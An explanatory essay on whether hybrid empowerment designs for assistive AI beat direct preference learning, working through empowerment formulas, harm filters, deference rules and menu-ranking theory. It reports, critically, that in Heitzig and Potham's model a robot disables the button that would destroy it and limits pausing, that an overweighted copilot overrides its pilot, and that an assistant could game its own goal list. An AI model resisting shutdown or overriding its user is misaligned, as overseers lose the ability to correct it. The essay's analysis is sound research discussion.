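# Whether hybrid empowerment designs keep any advantage over direct preference learning

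## Learning what people want, widening what they can do, and designs that mix the two

An assistive AI system works alongside a person or on their behalf, like a coding assistant that completes a function or a robot that clears a path. Researchers have built such systems in two broad ways. *Direct preference learning* estimates what the person wants from behaviour, ratings or language, and acts on the estimate. *Empowerment* methods leave the goal open and widen the range of things the person can bring about. The idea is that someone with more control over their surroundings is better placed to get whatever they want. Pure empowerment fails in ways that its own proponents describe, so designers add something to it, such as a stated goal or a rule about harm. The result is a *hybrid empowerment design*, and researchers can reasonably ask whether it still offers anything that a good preference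 learner lacks.

### States, actions, rewards and goals

Both approaches use terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trying actions and receiving scores, called *rewards*. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do in that state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A good policy has a high total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

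For a robot, the states are things like positions and obstacles. It is less obvious what the states and actions are for a language model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, treat the existing text as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, so each step appends a token. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a coarser view in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action.

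Assistance is hard because the assistant cannot observe the person's reward. The usual remedy combines a *goal prior*, which gives the probability of each possible goal before the assistant has any evidence about this person, with a *human model*, which describes how a person acts given a goal. Suppose someone in a corridor wants either the kitchen, to the left, or the garden, to the right, and the prior is even. Under the human model, people turn towards their goal 80% of the time. One left turn then raises the probability of "kitchen" from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%. If the person is actually looking for the cellar, which is not on the list, two left turns still lead the assistant to put 94% on the kitchen. This is an example of *misspecification*, in which the person's true goal or behaviour lies outside what the assistant's model allows.

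The most common model of human choice is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they approach always choosing the best option. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people also make systematic errors, from loss aversion or the framing of a question, that a single noise parameter cannot represent.

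### Direct preference learning and current practice

In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes what a person does and searches for a reward function under which those actions would make sense.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, works from ratings. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. In the standard model, as Liu and colleagues set it out, the probability that an annotator prefers response 1 to response 2 depends only on the gap between their rewards:

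P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Training then pushes the language model towards responses with high predicted reward, minus a penalty for drifting far from the original model. The penalty is a *regularizer*, a term that limits the damage when the main term, here the predicted reward, is wrong. The predicted reward is often wrong for some responses, and hard optimization tends to find the ones it overrates, such as very long ones. A variant called direct preference optimization fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

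In an *assistance game*, as *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines it, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, whose details only the person knows at the start. The assistant's success depends on that true reward and not on anyone's rating, so it gains nothing by fooling a rater and has a reason to resolve its uncertainty before acting. This requires heavy computation and an accurate human model. *AssistanceZero* made the computation work in a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible target houses. A simulated builder placed or broke 158 blocks on average with the assistant, compared with 200 alone, and the assistant built about 27% of the target. In the study with real people, the assistant built some walls too tall, but when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height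 and removed the rest.

In 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues called pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF the dominant recipe for general assistants, but the recipe has since broadened. Liu and colleagues list ratings by other AI models and automatic checks of mathematics and code among its extensions. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the vast majority of the company's alignment training for the Claude 4 models was chat-based RLHF data. Since then the company has added documents about a written constitution, examples that explain the reasons for a choice, and more varied training environments. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states the intended values in ordinary language, and Anthropic (2026) says in its model reports that one aim of post-training for its current models is behaviour in line with those values.

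A constitution of this kind describes how a developer wants an assistant to behave, but the assistant still has to infer each user's goal from the conversation. Because of such constitutions, though, a hybrid design in 2026 has to outperform more than a reward model fitted only to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Empowerment, measured in bits

The formal notion comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They were looking for a general-purpose drive for animals and robots, one that a designer would not have to rewrite for each task. An agent with a hundred available actions that all lead to the same perceived result has, they point out, no control at all. So they treat the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal by choosing a sequence of actions, and receives it as the reading on its own sensor some steps later. Empowerment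 is the capacity of that channel:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the action sequence, S is the later sensor reading, and I is the mutual information between them, which is the number of bits of information each gives about the other. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions.

When outcomes are certain, the formula only counts how many distinct ones a person can reach, and k outcomes give log₂ k bits. Someone locked in a room has 1 outcome and 0 bits. A person who can reliably reach any of 4 rooms has 2 bits, and 8 rooms give 3, so each doubling adds one bit. Unreliable actions give fewer bits. Two buttons with different effects give 1 bit if they always work, but only about 0.53 if each produces the other's effect one time in ten.

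The result also depends on what the sensor registers. Klyubin and colleagues calculate that a walker on an open grid can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. If they add a box that the walker can push and include the box's position in the sensor reading, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because different routes now leave the box in different places. If the designer leaves the box's position out of the reading and changes nothing else, empowerment returns to 5.93 bits everywhere.

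Klyubin and colleagues wrote about an agent's own empowerment, and summarized the idea as "keep your options open", everything else being equal. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed an assistant that increases the empowerment of the person it helps instead. If heavy objects block a hallway, the assistant moves them so the person can walk through, and it doesn't need to know where the person is going.

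Channel capacity measures how much influence a person would have if they chose their actions to maximize it. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) replaced it with *effective empowerment*, which measures the person's influence given how they actually act. It is the discounted sum over time of the mutual information between the person's current action and the state at a randomly drawn later moment. Suppose eight doors lead to eight rooms, and a resident uses only two of them, equally often. The capacity is 3 bits, while the effective figure is 1 bit and would fall to 0 if the resident always took the same door.

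The change makes estimation easier, since the assistant needs only samples of real behaviour, and it directs help towards places people actually go. It also makes the measure depend on habit. A person with one firm routine can appear as powerless as a prisoner, though averaging over many people or errands reduces this effect.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to coding assistants. Boilerplate is so predictable that a programmer's choices while typing it carry little information about what comes next. The team therefore trained an assistant to write the predictable stretch and then stop. They cut real programs at a random point and kept the longest continuation to which a language model still assigned a high enough probability. They used no ratings or estimate of the programmer's goal. In a study, 18 participants preferred this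 assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time.

The newest design counts the goals a person can attain, rather than distinguishable outcomes as the others do. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) estimate the discounted probability that a person would attain each goal they might have. They raise each probability to a power (they favour 2), sum the results and take the logarithm. If the person could attain any of k goals with certainty, the answer is again log₂ k. If there are four goals and each succeeds half the time, the answer is 0 bits, the same as for one certain goal, so the measure strongly favours options that people can rely on. The calculation needs a human model, but no belief about which goal the person actually has.

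### Where pure empowerment misfires

Myers and colleagues give the counterexample themselves. A family that has a child has far fewer options for holiday travel, but nobody wants an assistant that obstructs families from having children. If, to use invented numbers, the family had eight feasible destinations before the birth and four after, it would lose one bit. An assistant that maximizes bits and measures only travel options would therefore have a reason to obstruct the family from having a child.

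Obstruction also removes an option, the child, at the moment of choice, but the objective adds up influence over time, and every later year with four destinations instead of eight subtracts another bit. A child opens up possibilities too, but whether they outnumber the lost ones depends on which features of life the designer has put into the state, as it did with the box on the grid. The problem is the counting itself, because much of what people want involves giving up alternatives for one thing they care about, and a count of alternatives doesn't measure how much they care.

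In experiments by Du and colleagues, people steered a simulated spacecraft to a landing site with the help of a software copilot. When the designers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which kept the craft easy to control but stopped it from landing.

Designers have four main fixes for this. They can add a learned or stated goal to the objective alongside empowerment. They can restrict the variables so that only differences they consider important add bits. They can add a harm filter, which removes or discounts options that would injure the person or somebody else. They can also build in deference, so that the assistant does what the person asks even when that reduces options. Heitzig and Potham hope to get some of these effects without adding separate fixes. In their analysis, an assistant that maximizes their measure asks for confirmation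 of a risky order and then obeys, because a person whose orders never take effect cannot attain the goals behind them.

### What "just reward learning" could mean

Critics say that the patched design is reward learning with an extra term for keeping options open, and the empowerment literature gives them some support. Ellis and colleagues class empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games in which empowerment stands in for the person's unknown reward. Heitzig and Potham sketch a hybrid that replaces the sum over all possible goals with an average weighted by a prior over goals, which the assistant updates as it learns about the person. The hybrid would become an ordinary goal-inferring assistant if it updated quickly, and would remain purely empowering if it never updated.

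Still, the charge conflates three claims. The strongest is that, in every situation, the hybrid and some preference learner would rank the available actions in the same order. Without a restriction, this claim is trivial. Du and colleagues already feed human empowerment to their learning algorithm as part of the reward, so it is easy to find *some* reward function that reproduces the hybrid's choices. The claim becomes interesting if the matching reward must be one that a preference learner would plausibly have reached from a sensible prior over goals and the available evidence.

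The pure methods do look distinct in their learning procedure, meaning the data a designer has to collect and the models they have to fit. The coding assistant, for example, learned from existing programs without any ratings. Whether a hybrid can also do without ratings depends on what the designer adds to it, since any added goal has to come from somewhere.

Two systems could share nearly all of their training procedure and still fail in different situations. In the corridor example, an assistant that has only the kitchen and garden on its list may block the cellar stairs to clear the way to the kitchen, even though the person wants to reach the cellar. A term that rewards keeping options open would discourage this. But if the person wants the cellar bricked up, the same term would discourage the assistant from helping. Only matching rankings would guarantee that two systems fail in the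 same way, because they would then make the same choice in every situation.

A hybrid has an advantage here if it produces better outcomes for the person than direct preference learning does with equal tuning effort. Outcomes must be judged by the person's own goal, because a hybrid will naturally score well on empowerment in bits, and a preference learner on its own learned reward. Equal effort matters because a hybrid has at least one extra weight or rule to adjust. If its designer tries twenty settings for the hybrid and only one for the preference learner, the comparison mostly measures the effect of the extra search. Someone who picks the right variables for an empowerment measure has also told the assistant a good deal about what people want, so the preference learner should get that knowledge too, for instance as a better goal prior.

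## The values and weights that each patch adds back

The four fixes bring back some of the decisions that pure empowerment leaves out. Somebody has to choose a goal, a list of outcomes, a definition of harm or a rule for obeying, and usually a numerical weight for it.

A travel booking shows the effect of these choices. A person wants to visit one of three cities. Reaching the right one is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The assistant can book a fixed ticket to city A, whose expected value is p, the probability that the person wants A. It can also book a flexible ticket that is valid for all three cities. This ticket always gets the person to the right city but costs more, so it is worth 0.8. An assistant that maximizes expected value books the fixed ticket whenever p is above 0.8.

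### Mixing in a goal

Du and colleagues give the standard formula for mixing empowerment with something else:

reward = original reward + c_emp × human empowerment

The original reward covers whatever the designer can specify without knowing this person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The coefficient c_emp, which is zero or more, sets how much reward the assistant gets for each unit of empowerment.

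In the booking example, the second term is an option bonus with weight w. The flexible ticket leaves three cities open, so its bonus is w × log₂ 3, or about 1.58w. The fixed ticket's bonus is zero because it leaves only one city open.

| Weight w | Bonus for the flexible ticket | The assistant books the fixed ticket if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
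| above 0.126 | above 0.20 | never |

Once w passes 0.126, the flexible ticket scores more than 1, the most a fixed ticket can be worth. The assistant then refuses to book the fixed ticket even for someone who has certainly asked for A, and that person loses 0.2 on every trip. The copilot that hovered when its pilot wanted to land had the same problem. Only a narrow range of weights separates a cautious assistant from an obstructive one here, and a designer who sets one weight for all users applies it both to travellers who often change their plans and to those who never do.

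Du and colleagues chose the weight, c_emp, by training copilots with values from 0.00001 to 10 and counting successful landings. Performance was best at 0.001. The copilot could not see the landing site, but its original reward depended on landing there. The goal therefore influenced the copilot through both its reward and the choice of weight.

A weight found this way doesn't carry over to another system. To save computation, Du and colleagues replaced empowerment in bits with the variance of the craft's final position over ten random simulated flights, so their weight of 0.001 applies to units of variance. The size of the weight also doesn't show which term contributes more to performance. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) reports on controllers that balance pendulums by maximizing their own empowerment, not a person's. On a single pendulum, empowerment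 alone succeeded in 23% to 59% of trials, depending on the planning method. Combining it with a simple task cost, at a weight of only 0.0001, raised success to between 78% and 100%.

### Choosing which differences count

A designer who restricts the variables also changes what a given weight does. Suppose each of the three cities has two airports, and the flexible ticket is valid for all six. If the designer counts airports instead of cities, the ticket leaves log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, and the weight at which the assistant stops booking fixed tickets falls from 0.126 to 0.077. An assistant with w = 0.1 would book a fixed ticket for a traveller who was sure enough when the designer counted cities, but it never does when the designer counts airports, even though the traveller may not care which airport they use.

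Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that this kind of error has no upper limit. For example, an assistant could install one of two control panels. One sets a lamp to any of 100 shades, which gives 6.6 bits of empowerment, and the other opens any of four doors, which gives 2 bits. If everything the person might want is behind a door, the lamp panel is useless, but an assistant that maximizes empowerment installs it. The lamp panel's lead grows without limit as more shades are added.

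One response is to count the goals a person can attain, as Heitzig and Potham do. The lamp panel then scores badly, as long as the list of goals doesn't include shades of light. Heitzig and Potham require only that every possible state of the world satisfies at least one listed goal, and they acknowledge that the choice of goals can still distort the result. Some goals have many more variants than others, and some are much broader. For example, a list that includes "Paris by the morning train" and "Paris by the evening train" but only one entry for Rome counts Paris twice.

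To avoid writing a list of goals, Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state in the assistant's world model as a possible goal. The designer then decides how finely the model divides the world, which has much the same effect as choosing the list. They name both the level of detail and the choice of goals as possible sources of "convenient" errors. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues refer to a companion manuscript on how an assistant with this type of objective can game the choice of its own goal list.

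Some conclusions hold even under large changes to the list. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), analyses a robot that divides money between two people, who can each pay to have features of the world set the way they like. An equal split remains best whether all goals count the same, very specific goals count for less, or a goal's weight grows exponentially with how specific it is. However, the two people in this model are identical, which helps make an equal split best.

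The designer also has to choose a horizon, meaning how far ahead the assistant looks when it counts outcomes. Over a few seconds, hovering leaves a pilot the most positions to move to, but over a period long enough for the fuel to run out, a safe landing leaves more. A very long horizon penalizes almost any spending, such as buying a good dinner, because saving the money keeps more options open. By choosing the horizon, the designer decides how much the person's present enjoyment counts against their future freedom.

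### Limiting harm

A harm filter first needs a definition of harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened if the system had taken a default action:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the action taken)

Taking the maximum with zero stops benefits in some cases from cancelling losses in others. In the paper's example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but Treatment 1 makes nobody worse off than no treatment would. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without treatment.

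A harm-averse system then maximizes utility − λ × harm, where a larger λ gives harm more weight. Richens and colleagues tested this on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default. The best dose fell from 19.3 mg a day at λ = 0 to 17.3 mg at λ = 100. They also found that a somewhat lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the benefit by only 2%.

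So the filter needs a default action, a utility function, a causal model of what would have happened otherwise, and a value for λ. The default can matter more than λ. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Leaving the investment alone causes no harm, by definition, if that is the default. But if the default is to cancel and return the $80, leaving it alone harms Alice whenever the return is below $80, which happens about 42% of the time.

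The booking example behaves in the same way. With the flexible ticket as the default, a fixed ticket harms the traveller by 0.8 whenever they turn out to want B or C. The assistant then books the fixed ticket only when p is above 0.89 at λ = 1, or above 0.98 at λ = 10. With no ticket as the default, the fixed ticket never counts as harmful, and the threshold stays at 0.8 for every λ. Even with the flexible ticket as the default, the threshold never reaches 1, so a harm-averse assistant always honours a request that is certain, unlike an assistant with a heavily weighted option bonus.

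Other definitions of harm need similar inputs. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) adds a default level of utility and counts a person as harmed only if they fall below it. It also leaves open whose utility to use. If a parent refuses a child ice cream, whether the child is harmed may depend on whether the parent or the child defines what is good for the child. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also measures harm with a utility and a baseline decision. A designer who adds this type of filter to an empowerment method therefore has to say what is good for the person, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

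Richens and colleagues also prove a theorem that gives designers a reason to use harm filters, but not a reason to prefer hybrids to preference learning. It covers any objective that scores only actions and outcomes, including a reward model learned from human feedback. Under mild conditions, there is some change in how outcomes depend on actions after which a system that maximizes the objective does needless harm, even if it retrains in the new situation. Harm is needless if another action would have been at least as good for the person and less harmful. The theorem does not show that such a change is likely. The reward model lacks a causal model and a default to compare against, and a designer can add both to a preference learner just as they can to an empowerment method.

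Heitzig and Potham (2025) limit harm without a separate utility function. In their example, a robot decides whether to give someone a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. Having the pill gives the person one more option, but taking it ends almost all the others. If the person has 100 attainable goals and the robot multiplies the value of future power by 0.99 for each step of delay, it hands over the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million. With a factor of 0.9, the same formula gives about one in 90,000. The discount factor therefore affects how much risk of harm the robot accepts, although a designer might have chosen it for other reasons.

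Their 2026 paper also sketches a filter based on power. The robot learns and pursues its user's goals, but avoids any action expected to push people's total long-term power below its present level. This hybrid design uses current power as the baseline. If a designer applied the filter to the booking alone, it would rule out every fixed ticket, because any fixed ticket leaves the traveller with fewer cities than before.

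### Deferring to the person

People misspeak, and some actions are hard to undo, so a rule of deference has to specify when the assistant should obey, ask again or refuse.

Heitzig and Potham model the choice between obeying and asking again. A person wants a robot to do either A or B, and each time they speak there is a probability ε that they say the wrong one. The robot decides in advance on a number k of matching statements, one order plus k − 1 confirmations, and promises to act once it has them. If the statements conflict, the process starts again. Each statement takes one time step, and each step of delay multiplies the value of success by γ. The person's discounted chance of getting what they meant is then:

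γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

With an error rate of 10% and a discount of 0.99, this comes to 0.891 for k = 1, 0.964 for k = 2 and 0.958 for k = 3. The value is highest when the robot hears the request twice, so it asks for one confirmation and then obeys. Heitzig and Potham point out that a robot that maximizes channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because channel capacity doesn't account for human mistakes.

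The best number of confirmations depends heavily on the discount. Under the same formula, it is best to obey immediately at 0.93 and to ask for two confirmations at 0.995. The 2025 version of the model also gave two confirmations at 0.99, because it did not discount the first round of statements. A preference learner that started with equal probabilities for A and B and used the same discount would ask exactly as often as the empowerment robot, because A and B are interchangeable in this model and the robot therefore gives the person the most power by maximizing the discounted chance of doing what they meant.

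Whether confirmation is enough to book the fixed ticket also depends on the size of the option bonus. Suppose the traveller names the wrong city 10% of the time, the errors are independent, and all three cities are equally likely at first. One request for A raises p to 0.9, and a second raises it to about 0.994. At w = 0.1, where the threshold is 0.96, the assistant would book the ticket after the second request. At w = 0.13, no number of requests would be enough, and the designer would need a separate rule allowing confirmed requests to override the bonus.

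Heitzig and Potham's other main result about deference concerns switching the robot off. Their robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The person can attain y goals while the robot is running, but only x without its help. Each working button adds a little to the person's power, since they might want to pause or destroy the robot. In most of the cases Heitzig and Potham examine, the robot enables the pause button and disables the destroy button, because the person loses its help only temporarily if it is paused but permanently if it is destroyed.

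With y = 100, x = 90 and a discount of 0.99, the robot allows pausing only if it expects the person to press the button less than about one time in eleven. This is because the button adds about one goal to the person's total, while each step spent paused removes ten. The 2026 proof describes x and y as bits, but its arithmetic, like that of the 2025 version, uses them as numbers of goals.

The threshold therefore gets stricter as people come to depend on the robot. If the person could attain only 50 goals without it, then by the same calculation the robot leaves them the pause button only if they would use it at most about 1% of the time. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in the 2025 paper that a robot that considers itself very empowering might disable the button. This is a serious weakness, because the robot relies on its own estimate of how useful it is. If it greatly overrates its help,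 it has a stronger reason to stop people from pausing it, even though they have a good reason to do so.

The robot enables the destroy button only under stricter conditions. In the 2025 calculation, with the same discount and a 1% chance of pausing at each opportunity, the robot never enables the destroy button if the person also has a 1% chance of using it. If that chance is 0.1%, the robot enables the button only when the person could attain at least about 92 of the 100 goals without help.

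### What Heitzig and Potham leave open

Heitzig and Potham derive their formulas from axioms, such as the requirement that transferring power from a stronger person to a weaker one raise the total. The axioms determine the form of the objective, but someone still has to choose seven numbers.

| Parameter | What it trades off |
|---|---|
| γ_h, the person's discount | Goals the person can reach soon against goals that take longer |
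| γ_r, the robot's discount | People's power now against their power later |
| ζ, reliability preference | A few dependable options against many uncertain ones |
| ξ, inequality aversion | Protecting the person with least power against larger gains for others |
| η, aversion to inequality over time | A steady level of power against higher peaks |
| ρ, uncertainty aversion | A predictable result against a better but riskier one |
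| β_r, degree of maximization | Random mistakes by the robot against exploiting flaws in the measure |

Some of these values imply strong moral commitments. At ξ = 1, if two people have one bit of power each, no gain to one of them, however large, can make up for taking away the other's only bit. At ξ = 2, even gains to three other people with one bit each can't make up for that loss, and at ξ = 3, neither can gains to seven. In their 2025 simulation, Heitzig and Potham used ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and β_r = 5, and set both discount factors to 0.99.

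The table covers only the objective. The robot also needs a list of goals, a model of how the world works and a model of people, which in Heitzig and Potham's more detailed version includes people's habits and their beliefs about what others will do. To discourage the robot from making people dependent on it, Heitzig and Potham suggest having it assume some probability of breaking down at each step, and perhaps another of turning against people. The designer would have to choose those probabilities too.

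Heitzig and Potham defend their design by arguing that useful behaviour emerges from a single objective, so nobody has to impose it rule by rule. The argument has some merit. Their formula has no terms for confirmations or pause buttons. In the 2025 simulation, a robot in a small grid world had to help a person trapped behind a locked door without knowing where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, a sequence nobody had programmed.

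But parts of the result are built into the models. In the confirmation example, the robot promises to act after k matching statements, so it cannot refuse forever, and the analysis only determines k. In the 2025 paper, the simulated person expects the worst action that the robot has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption because it encourages the robot to make commitments, not because it is realistic. They chose the signs of η and ρ because they wanted a robot that reduces inequality over time and uncertainty. They also acknowledge that some of the incentives are built into the measure and that others emerge.

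A more useful test is whether a behaviour persists across reasonable settings. Asking for confirmation does not, since it disappears at a discount of 0.93. The robot's resistance to being destroyed is much more stable, and many designers would want to remove it. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they raise human power as the robot measures it. Their argument depends on the measure being right, but people would most want to be able to use a destroy button when it is wrong.

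### Whether preference learners have fewer settings

Defenders of hybrids can reply that preference learners also have tuned settings. A system that infers goals from behaviour needs a value for the rationality parameter β, and some such systems also need a list of possible goals, as did the one Du and colleagues used for comparison. RLHF needs a weight for its drift penalty, and someone has to choose the raters, whose tastes may differ from those of the users. So the existence of w or λ is not in itself a strong objection to hybrids.

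Whether a hybrid has more settings or only different ones depends on what it keeps. The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained has few settings, mainly the probability threshold that determines where it stops. But it is close to pure empowerment, and the number of settings grows as designers add patches.

Heitzig and Potham's robot needs no raters or drift penalty, but it adds parameters for reliability, inequality and uncertainty, and it keeps the rationality parameter. When the robot decides how many options to offer, the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is the person's rationality. At ζ = 2, this is about 6 options for β = 2 and about 19 for β = 3, so a designer who misjudges how well people choose will have the robot offer far too many or too few options.

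Some of the extra parameters address problems that a preference learner would also face. In the experiments in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), for instance, a user and a bystander have separate rewards, and any assistant that took both into account would need some way to weigh them. A preference learner would have to do the same if it served a household instead of one person.

A hybrid that adds an option bonus to a learned reward has all the settings of the preference learner, plus the bonus's weight, the horizon and the list of outcomes that count as different. A harm filter doesn't change the comparison, because a designer can attach the same one to either system.

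The number of settings matters less than whether evidence can correct a bad one. A designer can fit the rationality parameter to people's actual choices and check the drift penalty by collecting new ratings. The obvious way to set the weight w is to find out whether travellers are happier with the tickets they get at 0.05 or at 0.1, which is preference learning with a single parameter. Data about what each person wants for themselves cannot settle the level of inequality aversion, which determines how much one person's last remaining choice should count against gains for everyone else.

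## When counting a person's options amounts to predicting their reward

Critics who call a hybrid "just reward learning" rely on a link between how many options a person has and how much reward the person can expect. Their argument has four premises:

1. An assistant that doesn't know a person's goal should value a *menu*, meaning the set of options the person can later choose from, by the reward the person can expect from the best option on it.
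2. If no goal stands out, longer menus have a higher expected best reward, so counting options and predicting reward rank menus in the same order.
3. The two orders still match when outcomes are uncertain and people choose imperfectly.
4. The patches in a hybrid change only the goal prior or the reward.

If all four are true, a hybrid is a preference learner with an unusual prior over goals, and any other preference learner could get the same benefits by using that prior.

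### Menus with certain outcomes

Suppose there are N possible outcomes and the person wants exactly one of them, with each equally likely to be the one. Getting that outcome gives a reward of 1, and getting any other gives 0. A menu of k outcomes that the person can reach with certainty includes the right one with probability k/N, so its expected best reward is also k/N. Its empowerment is log₂ k. Both quantities rise with k, so they rank menus in the same order. With N = 8, a menu of two has an expected best reward of 0.25 and an empowerment of 1 bit, while a menu of four has 0.5 and 2 bits.

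This also works when goals aren't all-or-nothing, as long as the prior treats the outcomes as interchangeable, because the expected best reward can then depend only on the number of options. Economists who study freedom of choice reached the same conclusion. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes Kenneth Arrow's proposal to assign a probability to each preference a person might have, then average the value of the best available option across those preferences. Foster notes that this measure can reduce to a simple count of the options if every ordering of them is equally likely.

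A more general result comes from Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. Kreps considers someone who chooses a menu now and an option from it later, and assumes that a menu is at least as good as any part of it. A diner may strictly prefer a menu with fish and chicken to either dish alone, because they don't yet know what they will feel like eating. Kreps adds one more condition: if some extra options bring no benefit when added to a menu, they still bring none after the menu has grown in other ways. Any ranking of menus that meets these conditions, for a finite number of options, has the form

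value of menu = sum over possible tastes s of (max over options x on the menu of u(x, s))

where u(x, s) is how much the person would like option x if they turned out to have taste s.

A plain count of options meets both conditions, and so does a count that gives some options extra weight. So premise 2 holds when outcomes are certain. But the theorem covers so many rankings that we learn little about any particular assistant from the fact that it fits. Almost any sensible way of comparing menus will look like a prediction of reward for someone unsure what they will want.

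The ranking doesn't reveal the goal prior either. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that representations of this kind cannot separate a person's beliefs about their future tastes from the tastes themselves. A fire exit that someone needs on one day in a thousand, at stakes a thousand times higher, has the same weight in the sum as a front door they use daily. Since each weight combines likelihood with importance, an assistant can count options without assuming that all goals are equally likely. Designers can give this answer when critics object that counting options requires that absurd assumption.

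In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini identify the list of possible tastes by allowing the options on a menu to be lotteries. Choices under risk reveal more about a ranking than choices between certain outcomes do. Counting options and predicting reward also start to differ when choices involve risk.

### Whether every option should count the same

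An assistant could also count options without predicting anything. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, prove that three axioms about freedom force a plain count:

- Any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom, which is none.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which offers more freedom.

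The proof starts with menus of one option, which all rank equally. Adding an option to each makes all menus of two rank equally, and repeating this step covers menus of every size. The second axiom then ranks larger menus above smaller ones. The proof doesn't use goals or probabilities. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the resulting rule naive.

It implies that choosing among three infections offers as much freedom as choosing among three holidays. The economist Amartya Sen answered their paper and several others in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990). According to Foster, Sen generally holds that the freedoms that matter are freedoms to achieve "beings and doings" that people value and have reason to value, so a measure of freedom needs some information about what people want. Foster calls the plain count profoundly arbitrary for the same reason.

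Heitzig and Potham are inspired by Sen, but one of their axioms is close to the one that produces the infections problem. It requires a person's power to depend only on how attainable their possible goals are, not on which goals those are. Swapping a holiday for an equally attainable infection therefore leaves the person's power unchanged, as long as both are on the list of goals. A designer can keep infections off the list, but only by using some knowledge of what people want.

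This dispute bears on premise 1. Someone who values choice for its own sake will say that a menu can be worth more than the reward from its best option. In Foster's example, a graduate named Jill would choose civil engineering from a wide range of careers. If engineering were the only career open to her, she would have the same job but less freedom. However, a test of whether an assistant helps people has to use what they want. If Jill cares about having had a choice, that belongs in her reward, and a preference learner can learn it. If she doesn't care, an assistant that sacrifices something else to give her more choice is not helping her by her own standards. Premise 1 is therefore acceptable for comparing assistants, though it isn't a complete theory of freedom.

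Combining a count with preferences can also produce a ranking that isn't transitive. Transitivity means that if menu X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* examines Sen's suggestion that information about preferences should supplement a freedom ranking. The combined ranking is guaranteed to be transitive only if the person's preferences already agree with the freedom ranking wherever it applies. Hybrids that add a weighted bonus avoid this problem because they rank actions by a single number, but somebody has to choose the weight.

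### Uncertain outcomes

If a person again has eight equally likely goals, an assistant might have to choose between a guaranteed menu of four outcomes and a coin flip that gives the person either one outcome or all eight. The coin flip has an expected reward of (1/8 + 1)/2, or 0.56, compared with 0.50 for the guaranteed menu. Its average empowerment is (0 + 3)/2, or 1.5 bits, compared with 2 bits for the menu. A preference learner takes the coin flip, and an assistant that maximizes average empowerment takes the menu. They choose differently because empowerment here is the logarithm of the number of options, so going from four options to eight adds one bit, the same as going from one to two, although it adds four times as much expected reward.

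Critics have a good reply, which is to change the prior. Say there are three equally popular outcomes. Of the people the assistant might help, 58.5% want only one of them, and 41.5% would be equally happy with either of two. Then a menu of one satisfies 47.2% of people, a menu of two satisfies 80.5%, and a menu of three satisfies everyone. The gains of 33.3 and 19.5 percentage points are exactly proportional to the gains in bits, which are 1 and 0.585. So when choosing among gambles over menus, a preference learner with this prior would always make the same choice as an assistant that maximizes average bits. The same construction works for any number of outcomes, with a different mix of picky and flexible people.

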